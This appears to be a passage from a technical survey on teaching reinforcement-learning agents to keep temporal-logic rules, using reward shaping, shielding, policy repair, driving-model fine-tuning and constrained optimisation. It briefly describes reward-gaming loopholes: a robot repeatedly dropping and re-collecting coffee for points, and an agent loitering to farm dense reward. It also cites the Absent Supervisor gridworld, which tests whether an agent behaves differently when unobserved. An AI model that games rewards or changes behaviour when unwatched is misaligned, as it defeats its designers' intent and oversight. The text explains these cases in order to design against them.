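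Repair is defensible because the original specification never covered these situations. It is an if-then statement, so once an assumption fails, any action satisfies it. No controller could have kept both pump guarantees, and the repair at least records which one was dropped, which makes it more useful than a shield that silently stops working.

Someone still has to decide which guarantee to give up. In the mine, Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule because they consider an explosion the greater danger, but the two formulas don't express that judgement. The search favours small changes, but as a last resort it can replace a guarantee with one that is always true and therefore requires nothing. A designer could mark some guarantees as untouchable and have the system alert a person when no other repair works. That person may have little time to act, because a mine with high water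 can flood while the agent is paused.

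## How can training repair a policy that breaks rules?

A shield blocks forbidden actions but does not teach the policy to avoid them, so engineers have to keep it running. Training can instead change the policy until it follows the rule without a shield. To do this, engineers have to turn the rule into a training signal, such as a reward, an extra term in the training loss or a set of corrected actions to imitate. The choice of signal can determine whether the policy learns the rule. On one task, agents failed to learn a rule from a sparse reward in two million episodes, but learned it from a shaped reward in at most 3,000.

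### Three rewards from one rule

The expected value of a sparse acceptance reward of 1 is the probability of satisfying the rule, which is exactly what the designer wants to reward. But the agent learns nothing until it succeeds by accident. If an office robot must collect coffee, then mail, then reach the office, and random exploration completes each stage with a probability of 1 in 50, the robot will succeed about once in 125,000 episodes. Every other episode gives a reward of 0, even if the robot collects both the coffee and the mail. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, lists sparse rewards among the main reasons why learning from logical rules scales badly to long tasks.

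Robustness gives a graded reward, so the agent can tell a near miss from a gross violation, but the reward can still come late. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* that the robustness reward of Li and colleagues is computed from the whole trace, so the agent receives it only at the end.

A shaped reward gives the robot credit for progress during the episode. In the office, the robot could receive some reward for the coffee and an additional reward for the mail, long before it first completes the task.

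### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged

Paying for progress can backfire. If the robot earns a point whenever it picks up the coffee, and it can also put the coffee down, it may do nothing else all day. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, avoids this by charging for lost progress. With a discount factor γ, each change in the potential Φ earns the reward

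F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For an episode of three steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + (γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

The intermediate terms cancel with discounting too, so the sum over an episode of any length H is γᴴΦ_H − Φ₀. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ₀, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's return from a given start then shifts by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

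In Bacchiani's undiscounted version, the final potential instead depends on whether the monitor accepts. Suppose the office robot's potential is −3 at the start, −2 with coffee, −1 with coffee and mail, and 0 once it has delivered both. An episode that ends without delivery gets a final potential of −3, whatever the robot had collected:

| Episode | Shaping rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, mail, office | +1, +1, +1 | 3 |
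| Coffee, mail, then time runs out | +1, +1, −2 | 0 |
| Coffee, puts it down, coffee again, then time runs out | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 |

The totals match a sparse reward of 3, but the robot gets its first feedback at the coffee machine. If the designer added this shaping to an ordinary task reward, the 3 points would act as a bonus for keeping the rule and could change which policy is best.

### Dense rewards from quantitative monitors

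Adalat and Belardinelli replace the true-or-false facts of LTLf with values between 0 and 1. They combine these values by taking minima and maxima, as in robustness, except that the value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ. Their monitor stores the running minima and maxima in registers. At every step, it gives a reward equal to the formula's current value multiplied by a weight.

One example is CartPole, with the added goal of moving the cart to position 2. The fact "balanced" has the value (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, which is 1 for an upright pole and 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. If the pole tilts by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 radians in three successive steps, the values are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.76. The rule "always balanced" gives rewards of 0.90, 0.52 and 0.52 times its weight, because the register keeps the lowest value so far. The fact "at the goal" has the value 0.25 when the cart is a quarter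 of the way there. With a true-or-false monitor, it would be false until the cart is within 0.1 of the goal.

Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward of 0 or less for the rest of the episode and cancels the rewards from all other rules, so the agent can't make up for an unsafe act by doing well afterwards.

Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents in 12 environments with three rewards: the one that came with the environment, a true-or-false monitor and a quantitative monitor. The table shows a separate measure of task completion, which the agents never saw, averaged over training:

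| Environment | Original reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| CartPole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
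| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one everywhere except Frozen Lake, and by a wide margin in Acrobot and Pendulum. It helped least on the small grids. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance to the goal is a poor guide there because it ignores obstacles. The quantitative monitor beat the original rewards in only three environments, and in one of those by a tenth of a point. Some of its lead over the true-or-false monitor may also come from how performance was measured, since task completion in CartPole is the average of the same two values that the quantitative monitor rewards.

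These rewards are not potential-based, so the cancelling argument does not apply to them. Suppose the rule is "eventually goal", reaching the goal ends the episode, and there is no discounting. An agent that waits for 100 steps at a spot where the reward is 0.9 per step collects 90, while one that walks straight to the goal collects little more than 1. A designer who uses these dense rewards still has to measure how often the trained policy keeps the rule.

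### When the reward decides whether the agent learns

Bacchiani's audit includes two grid tasks from earlier work on shielding. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agent must visit the coloured cells in order without hitting a wall, and after three bombs in a row its next step must be free of bombs. On a 15 × 9 grid, it must visit the coloured cells without ever colliding with a moving enemy, and must always get away after a close approach. Two further tasks come from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. In Absent Supervisor, the agent must behave as well without a supervisor as with one. In Whisky-and-Gold, it must fetch gold without drinking whisky, because whisky makes its later actions unreliable.

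| Task | Task reward only | Sparse acceptance | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9 grid with an enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky-and-Gold | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Each number is a count of training runs that ended with a policy that keeps the rule. Each run had its own random seed. In Absent Supervisor, the unsuccessful policies kept the rule in half of their episodes.

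As expected, the task reward failed on the first two grids, because it does not depend on the rule. Sparse acceptance also failed, although it has the same best policies as the shaped reward. The rule was therefore learnable, but the agents never found a policy that keeps it. Bacchiani trained the sparse agents for up to two million episodes and the task-reward agents for up to one million, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. In Whisky-and-Gold, however, the task reward succeeded after longer training.

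These agents used tables of Q-values and explored by taking random actions, at a rate that fell from 30% to 2%. A better exploration method might succeed with the sparse reward. All eleven runs with that reward failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 24%. Still, a designer whose agent never follows a rule should try a shaped reward before concluding that the rule is impossible to follow.

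### Learning from a safety controller

A policy often does its task well but breaks only one rule. Retraining it from scratch would discard what it has learned, and the original reward or data may be gone. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts from such a policy and pairs it with a safety controller. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to check whether the system can still be kept safe over the next few steps if it takes the policy's action. If not, the controller substitutes another action.

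The simplest repair treats these substitutions as lessons. Zhou and colleagues run the pair, record every state with the action actually taken, and train the policy to imitate the record. They repeat this until the controller no longer intervenes. The result is safer but can be worse at the task, because a safety controller knows nothing about the task. If the original policy was optimal and each step costs between 0 and 1, they prove that the interventions add at most

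ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

to the cost of an H-step episode, where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions. If 10% of 100-step episodes contain a single intervention and none contains more, the bound is 10. If 5% also contain a second and 1% a third, it rises to about 64. The actual loss may be far smaller, but repeated interventions can be much more expensive than isolated ones.

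To limit the loss, Zhou and colleagues look for the safe policy that deviates least from the original:

minimise Σ ‖π_new(x) − π_old(x)‖², subject to every visited state x being safe.

The difficulty is that the deviation depends on the weights of the network, while safety depends on the states the system passes through. They get round it by working on the traces:

1. Carry out the simple repair to obtain safe traces.
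2. Adjust each trace so that its actions move closer to those the original policy would have chosen, while all its states remain safe.
3. Train the policy on the adjusted traces.
4. Repeat the simple repair if the safety controller intervenes again, and stop when the deviation no longer falls.

In the Mountain Car task, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but broke a new speed limit at the summit. Both repairs made the policy obey the limit. The simple repair raised the average to 89.3 steps (6.6% more), and the minimal-deviation repair raised it to 84.9 (1.3% more).

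The other test was a simulated roundabout with a patch of ice. The rule required the car to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it. The original policy, trained to drive at 8 metres per second, broke this rule.

| Controller on the icy roundabout | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
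| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-deviation repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the car with the simple repair still steered inward where it had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the car with the minimal-deviation repair stayed in its lane. Speed was another reason to move the rule into the policy. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds per decision, 13 times the car's control interval of 0.03 seconds, while the network took 0.0003 seconds.

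Neither repair proves the policy safe. The simple repair stops after one batch of traces in which the controller never intervenes, and a batch was 20 traces for Mountain Car and 10 for the roundabout. Ten traces without an intervention would, alone, be compatible with interventions in up to about 26% of runs.

### Searching for failures to repair

Zhou and colleagues learn only from dangers that the policy happens to meet. Counterexample-guided repair looks for them deliberately. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the loop:

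1. Search for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy breaks the rule.
2. Change the policy until it keeps the rule from all the counterexamples found so far.
3. Search again and add any new ones to the collection. Stop if the policy now keeps the rule from every state in it.

Old counterexamples stay in the collection, so the loop cannot end if fixing a new failure has brought back an old one. The paper's contribution is to the second step, where it uses safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate how safe the policy's behaviour will be.

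The guarantee depends on how the loop searches for counterexamples. A verifier either finds one or proves that none exists, so if the loop ends, the policy is safe. The loop may never end, though, because each change to the policy can create new failures elsewhere. With the search-based testing methods described earlier, the loop ends when the search finds no more failures, but some may remain.

Both forms of repair have to run the policy or analyse a model of its environment. Sometimes engineers have only a fixed set of recordings. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, handle this case for policies built on transformers, the networks behind language models, which generate a trajectory one token at a time. They train with the loss

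L = αL_rule + (1 − α)L_data,

where L_data measures how badly the network predicts the recordings and L_rule falls as the trajectories it generates become more likely to keep the rule. The monitor normally gives a yes-or-no verdict, which has no gradient, so they use a differentiable approximation of it. This works for any LTLf formula, including rules such as "eventually goal" that an ordinary shield cannot enforce. On navigation tasks, Ansarifard and colleagues found that the extra term made policies keep the rules more often while their return stayed competitive.

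### Fine-tuning a driving model on the Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with recorded data. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a text prompt and outputs a physical action. The one in this experiment has about two billion parameters. It receives a camera image of the road ahead, the state of the car and a navigation instruction, and it outputs throttle and steering values and a written explanation.

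Dagda and colleagues first trained the model to imitate an automated driver on a set of about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They then fine-tuned it with three checks based on the UK Highway Code:

- **Safe speed (Rule 125).** The car must not exceed the lowest of four speed thresholds, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The gap must be at least a base stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of four factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle.
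- **Road-user priority (Rule H).** The car must start to slow down in certain situations, for example when a pedestrian is waiting to cross the road it is turning into.

For each image, a second vision-language model extracts facts such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing", and a logic program works out which rules apply. The driving model proposes four candidate actions, drawn at random around its preferred one. A simple model of the car's motion predicts where each candidate would lead a moment later, and each rule then scores it: +1 if the candidate keeps the rule, −1 if it breaks it and 0 if the rule does not apply. A rule therefore earns nothing for vacuous satisfaction. The reward for a candidate action a is

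R = (average score of the rules that apply) + 0.05 × (share of them kept) − ‖a − a*‖²,

where a* is the action the automated driver took. Suppose two rules apply and the automated driver broke one of them. Copying it exactly earns 0 + 0.025 − 0 = 0.025. A candidate that keeps both rules but differs by 0.5 in throttle earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80, so training pulls the model away from its teacher.

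They compared three optimisers, which all make a candidate more likely if it did better than the others for the same image. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) does this separately for the rule reward and the imitation penalty before combining them, so that neither dominates just because its numbers are larger. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

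Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it gives a trivial difference between candidates as much weight as a large one. For rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the best candidate gets an advantage of 1.26 under GRPO and 0.02 under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. For rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, it gets 1.21 under GRPO and 0.5 under Dr. GRPO.

The table shows the results on about 3,600 test images. A rule's score is its average over the images where it applies.

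| Measure | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Average steering error | 18.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

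Before fine-tuning, the model had an overall pass rate of 92.9% but never gave way when it should have. Fine-tuning fixed most or all of these failures and raised compliance with the speed rule on icy roads from 43.6% to 100%. The overall pass rates of the three optimisers are too close to rank, since each varies by about half a point between training runs. Dr. GRPO was clearly better at giving way, but its runs also left out a penalty, used with the other two, for drifting from the imitation-trained model. The comparison therefore can't show whether Dr. GRPO did better because of its missing division.

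Following distance hardly improved. A score of 0.80 means the car was still too close in about 10% of the images where the rule applied, compared with about 13% before. Dagda and colleagues point out that the right gap changes constantly with the car in front, the traffic lights and the road. The method may also be partly responsible, because if the car is already much too close, no throttle setting restores the gap within a moment. All four candidates then score −1, so the rule doesn't help the optimiser choose between them.

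To see what each rule contributed, Dagda and colleagues retrained the model with one rule at a time missing from the reward. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. The results support this for following distance, where violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the distance rule, but not for giving way. Violations of the priority rule rose from 0% to 6.1% without that rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. They also did not retrain the model with the imitation penalty alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came simply from imitating the automated driver for longer.

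Dagda and colleagues write that the rule reward causes no trade-off between safety and performance, by which they mean closeness to the automated driver's throttle and steering. The model predicted the next five actions for recorded scenes but never drove the car, so its mistakes could not add up over a journey. The reward had no separate terms for completing the route, smoothness or comfort. On straight roads, the Dr. GRPO model braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two models, and accelerated in 4% rather than about 10%. A car that drives like this may well arrive later, but the study does not measure how much task return is lost.

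The same checks supplied both the training reward and the test score. If the second model fails to detect a pedestrian, the priority rule does not apply, and the car passes without slowing down.

### Refining a rule that is too coarse to learn

Sometimes the agent fails because the rule gives it too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that rewrites such rules. It works on specifications in SpectRL, a language that builds tasks out of "reach this region while staying inside that one", joined by "then" and "or". The program draws the specification as a graph whose edges are these small tasks, and a learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. Where a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn:

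1. Shrink the target region to the part that agents actually reach, or remove places where they failed from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along successful routes.
3. Restrict the starting region to the states from which agents succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another region of the graph.

Every change AutoSpec makes to a rule leaves it at least as strict as before, so any trace that satisfies the refined rule also satisfies the original. The specification repair by Georgescu and colleagues instead weakens guarantees that the agent can no longer meet.

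In one test of AutoSpec, an agent had to cross a map of nine rooms to a target region that overlapped a blocked room. Agents that entered the blocked part got stuck, and only 15% of runs succeeded. AutoSpec collected the points where successful runs had entered the target, drew the smallest convex shape around them, and kept only the part of the target inside it. Success rose to 85%. The agent's task was the same, but the rule no longer led it into the blocked part. However, a convex shape would still include a blocked area that lay between two good ones.

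On randomly generated maps of 100 rooms, refinement raised the success probability from about 20% to about 60%, and the average running time from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from, so the gain depends on the learning algorithm. Ambadkar and colleagues got it to work with DiRL, which explores the edges one after another, but not with LSTS, which spreads its effort over all of them. With LSTS, the agents never completed some of the edges of a 100-room task, so AutoSpec lacked the successful runs it needed for refinement.

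### What no number of samples can guarantee

For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that they will very probably find a policy close to the best within a number of samples that one can calculate in advance from the size of the problem and the accuracy required. No algorithm can give this guarantee for general temporal rules on endless runs. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves this even for simple safety rules.

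A machine with two states, "working" and "broken", shows why. The rule is "always not broken". At every step the agent chooses the left or the right setting. One setting is harmless, and the other breaks the machine permanently with a tiny probability δ. The agent does not know which setting is harmless.

If the agent always chooses the harmless setting, it keeps the rule with probability 1. If it always chooses the other, its probability of keeping the rule for n steps is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, however small δ is. Any policy has to use at least one of the settings infinitely often, so no policy is close to the best in both possible worlds. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can do no better than toss a coin once and stick with the result, which gives a satisfaction probability of 0.5 in each world.

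No fixed number of samples is always enough. For a million samples, choose δ = 0.0000001. The machine then has at least a 90% chance of surviving all of them, even if the agent tries only the dangerous setting. If it does survive, the data look the same in both worlds, and the algorithm can only guess. The same argument works for any other number of samples, because δ can be chosen after that number is known. The proof by Alur and colleagues also chooses δ after the number of samples.

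A fixed horizon removes the problem. If each episode lasts 100 steps, the dangerous setting breaks the machine with a probability of at most 100δ, or 0.00001 in this example. A danger too rare to show up in the samples then makes little difference. To get within 0.01 of the best policy, the agent only has to detect values of δ above 0.0001, and trying a setting 30,000 times reveals such a danger with a probability of about 95%.

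Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that a rule has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, which means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 20 steps" is finitary, but "eventually goal" and "always not broken" are not. This restriction holds even if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. It does not affect the experiments described above because their episodes have a time limit, which makes every rule finitary.

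Knowing something about the transition probabilities also helps. Jothimurugan notes that existing guarantees for logical rules assume such knowledge, such as the smallest nonzero probability. If the agent knew that δ was either 0 or at least 0.001, about 3,000 tries would expose a dangerous setting 95% of the time. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) offers a guarantee for general rules on endless runs. The theorem implies that the number of samples this guarantee requires must depend on something about the environment besides its size.

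## How can one policy balance a rule against task return?

A policy that learns to follow a rule may get a lower task return. Some rules raise the return, as LEGIBLE's did, and need no balancing. For other rules, a designer has to decide how much return to give up. The designer can express this decision as a weight, a minimum probability of satisfying the rule, or a strict order of priority, and each can lead to a different policy.

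### Three formulations and four policies

Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and P(π) its satisfaction probability. The three formulations are:

- Weighted sum: maximise J(π) + w·P(π), where the designer chooses the weight w.
- Minimum satisfaction: maximise J(π) subject to P(π) ≥ p, where the designer chooses p.
- Strict priority: maximise J(π) among the policies with the highest achievable P(π).

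Suppose a designer has four policies for a delivery robot. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three different weights:

| Policy | Return | Satisfaction | w = 2 | w = 20 | w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.60 | 11.2 | 22.0 | 130 |
| B | 8 | 0.95 | 9.9 | 27.0 | 198 |
| C | 3 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 23.0 | 203 |
| D | 5 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 24.2 | 197 |

Policy A scores highest when the weight w is below about 5.71, B when w is between about 5.71 and 100, and C when w is above 100. A and B tie when 10 + 0.60w = 8 + 0.95w, which gives w = 2/0.35 ≈ 5.71. B and C tie when 8 + 0.95w = 3 + w, which gives w = 100.

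No weight w makes D the best policy, because D beats B only if w is above 300 and beats C only if w is below 50. A designer who only tries different weights will therefore never find D, even though no other single policy dominates it, meaning that none is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A and B keep the rule less often than D, and C earns a lower return.

This is no loss if the robot may switch policies between episodes. Running B in three of every five episodes and C in the other two gives an average return of 6 and a satisfaction probability of 0.97, which beats D on both measures.

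The weight converts the probability of satisfying the rule into points of return. At w = 20, one percentage point of satisfaction is worth 0.2 points of return. If all task rewards are multiplied by ten, the weights at which policies tie rise to 57.1 and 1,000, so the old weight of 20 selects A, which breaks the rule in 40% of episodes.

A minimum satisfaction probability doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer requires 0.90, the best single policy is B, with a return of 8. If the requirement only has to hold on average, the robot can do better by running A in one episode out of seven and B in the rest:

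- satisfaction: (0.60 + 6 × 0.95)/7 = 0.90
- return: (10 + 6 × 8)/7 ≈ 8.29

The extra 0.29 points come from running some episodes under the riskier policy, A. A person who meets the robot during one of A's episodes faces a 40% risk of a violation, although the average across all episodes is 10%. A's episodes are a seventh of the total but contain 57% of the violations. If every episode has to meet the requirement, the designer should use B alone.

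Strict priority selects C, which has 5 points less return than B but 5 percentage points more satisfaction. It would still select C if B satisfied the rule 99.99% of the time. It also requires very accurate measurements, since 300 episodes without a violation aren't enough to distinguish C from a policy that satisfies the rule 99.5% of the time. Strict priority is therefore most practical when a program can compute satisfaction exactly.

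### Adjusting the weight during training

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they can't handle a minimum satisfaction probability directly. The usual solution is to turn the requirement into a term with its own weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(P(π) − p)

For a fixed λ, the part −λp is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises the weighted sum with w = λ. The difference is that the training program changes the weight as it goes:

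λ ← max(0, λ + α(p − P(π)))

Here α is a step size. If the policy breaks the rule too often, λ rises and the penalty for violations grows, while λ falls if the policy follows the rule more often than required. The designer sets p and doesn't have to guess the weight.

The tie at 5.71 can make such training oscillate. Suppose p = 0.90, α = 1, λ starts at 0, and training always finds the best of the four policies for the current weight. At first A is best. It falls 0.30 short of the requirement, so λ rises by 0.30 per update and reaches 6.0 after 20 updates. B is then best and exceeds the requirement by 0.05, so λ falls by 0.05 per update and reaches 5.70 after six updates. A is then best again, and one update raises λ back to 6.0. The cycle repeats, with one update under A and six under B.

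Over a full cycle, the return averages 8.29 and the satisfaction probability averages 0.90, the same as for the best mixture. But no single policy in the cycle has these values, and if training stops at the wrong moment, the engineer is left with A. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 5.71 but doesn't remove the problem, because both policies score 13.43 at the tie and no weight makes the mixture score higher than both. The engineer can store both policies and draw one at random for each episode, or keep only a policy that meets the requirement by itself. A neural network changes gradually during training, so it may swing less than the policies in this example.

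### Why endless runs are harder

The four policies run in episodes that end, but some rules, such as "visit the charger again and again", apply to runs that never end. The return on such runs is usually discounted, so it depends almost entirely on the early steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 10, and the steps after the first 44 contribute less than 1% of that total. The charger rule depends only on what happens later, because no finite number of early steps can satisfy or break it.

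This lets the robot keep postponing what the rule requires. Suppose it earns 1 per step in a yard and nothing at the charger. A policy that stays in the yard for n steps and then starts visiting the charger keeps the rule with probability 1 for any n. Its return rises with n, so waiting one step longer is always better, but a robot that waits forever breaks the rule. Therefore, no best policy exists under either strict priority or a weighted sum.

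Discounting the rule as well creates another problem, because it favours speed over reliability. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches an accepting state of the rule's automaton, and γ = 0.99. A 10-step route that fails one time in ten has an expected discounted reward of 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81, while a 100-step route that never fails has 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

### Strict priority with a known model

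Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, find the policy with the highest discounted return among those that satisfy a rule with probability 1. They avoid endless postponement by considering only policies that always take the same action in the same state of the product of environment and automaton. In the yard example, such a policy either leaves for the charger at once or never leaves, because its action can't depend on how many steps have passed. A finite product has finitely many such policies, so one of them must be best.

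The method needs the transition probabilities and works as follows:

1. Build the product of the environment and the rule's automaton.
2. Make a second copy with an extra end state. In this copy, every accepting transition leads to the end state with some fixed probability. A policy reaches the end state with certainty exactly when it satisfies the original rule with certainty.
3. Describe the policy by two sets of numbers. In the second copy, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s before it reaches the end state. In the original product, y(s, a) is a discounted count, in which a visit at step t counts as γᵗ.
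4. Choose x, y and the policy together so that the return is as high as possible.

Two counts are necessary because of the mismatch between return and rule. If a robot passes a cell at steps 0, 10 and 20 and γ = 0.9, the plain count is 3 and the discounted count is 1 + 0.35 + 0.12 = 1.47. The return is Σ r(s, a)·y(s, a), while x shows whether the robot is certain to reach the end state. The discounted count must also balance in every state:

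Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ y(s′, a′)·p(s | s′, a′)

where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The plain count obeys the same equation without γ, and exactly one expected arrival must occur at the end state.

All these conditions are linear, but x and y could still describe two different policies, one that keeps the rule and one that earns the return. To prevent this, Kalagarla and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable for each state and action. If the variable is "no", both counts for that action must be zero, and each state may have at most one "yes". The result is a mixed integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist.

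In their main example, a robot in a nursery has to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger after each check and always avoid a danger zone. If it stays beside the baby for more than one step, it must notify an adult. Each move goes sideways 20% of the time. The rule's automaton has 57 states, so its product with the 20-cell grid has 1,140, and the solver took less than ten minutes. When upward moves earned less than other moves, the best policy used them less but still kept the rule with certainty.

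Running time depends on the rewards as well as the size of the grid. On a 100-cell grid, the solver took 46 seconds when being with the baby earned 10 points per step, and 85 minutes when it earned 50. The method also has no solution if no policy is certain to keep the rule, even if one can keep it with probability 0.99.

### Strict priority with average reward

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, replace the discounted return with the average reward per step. Like the rule, this average does not depend on how a run begins. Their method also learns from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities.

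One of their examples resembles the yard and the charger. It has two states, and the agent earns 1 for each step it stays in the first and nothing for moving between them. The rule requires it to visit the second state again and again. If it stays in the first state for k steps, visits the second and returns, its average reward is k/(k + 2). With k = 198, that is 0.99, so giving the rule strict priority lowers the average reward very little here. No policy with finite memory can follow the rule and average 1, but a policy that makes each stay longer than the last can.

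To train such a policy, Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine with two modes. In the first, the agent collects its ordinary reward, and at each step the machine switches to the second mode with a small probability β. In the second, the agent receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition, which returns the machine to the first mode. The agent therefore spends most of its time on the task but must regularly make progress on the rule. If β is small enough and the other penalties are large enough, the best policy for this reward satisfies the rule with the highest possible probability, and its average reward is as close to the best achievable as the designer wants.

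In seven test tasks with 2 to 28 environment states, the trained policies satisfied the rule with probability 1. The average reward was 0.999 in the two-state example, where the upper limit is 1. In five grid tasks, the average reward was within 0.004 of the best value, and in the remaining task it was 0.1 below the best value.

The method works only for rules that cannot be broken in a finite number of steps. This excludes "always not hazard", which the agent breaks as soon as it enters a hazard. The method also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Under these conditions, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the rule is always 0 or 1, so the designer never has to accept a value in between, such as 0.95.

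### Cycle experience replay

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, address the same kind of problem for neural networks in continuous environments, where nobody can list the states. They too want the highest return among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. In practice they maximise

J(π) + λV(π),

where V is a substitute for the satisfaction probability. The agent earns a reward each time it reaches an accepting state, discounted by the number of earlier visits but not by the time between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first visit earns 0.9, the second 0.81, and an endless series of visits earns 9 in total, however slow it is. A slow but reliable route therefore loses nothing to a fast, risky one.

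Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough weight guarantees priority for the rule. Suppose the policies with the highest V beat all others by more than a gap ε. If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, it is enough that

λ > (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. But there may be no gap if the robot can mix policies, because it can get arbitrarily close to C's satisfaction by running C in nearly every episode and B in the rest. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since any weight above 100 selects C in the four-policy example, even with mixing. Designers rarely know the gap, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

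The rule reward is also sparse. In FlatWorld, the simplest test, the agent must repeatedly visit a red, a green and a yellow region and always avoid a blue one. It also collects small task rewards in purple regions. At first it finds purple regions easily but almost never completes a full round, so it may learn to ignore the rule.

Cycle experience replay, or CyclER, rewards partial progress. Before training, a program lists the paths through the automaton from the start to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next. After each episode, CyclER measures how far the agent got along each path and gives the reward for the path with the most progress. On a path with three transitions, each transition gives a reward of 1/3, but only once until the agent reaches an accepting state, so the agent can't get more reward by repeating a step.

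Suppose the agent visits red and then green before the episode ends. The program compares three paths:

| Path to the accepting state | Reward for this episode |
|---|---|
| All three colours at once | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

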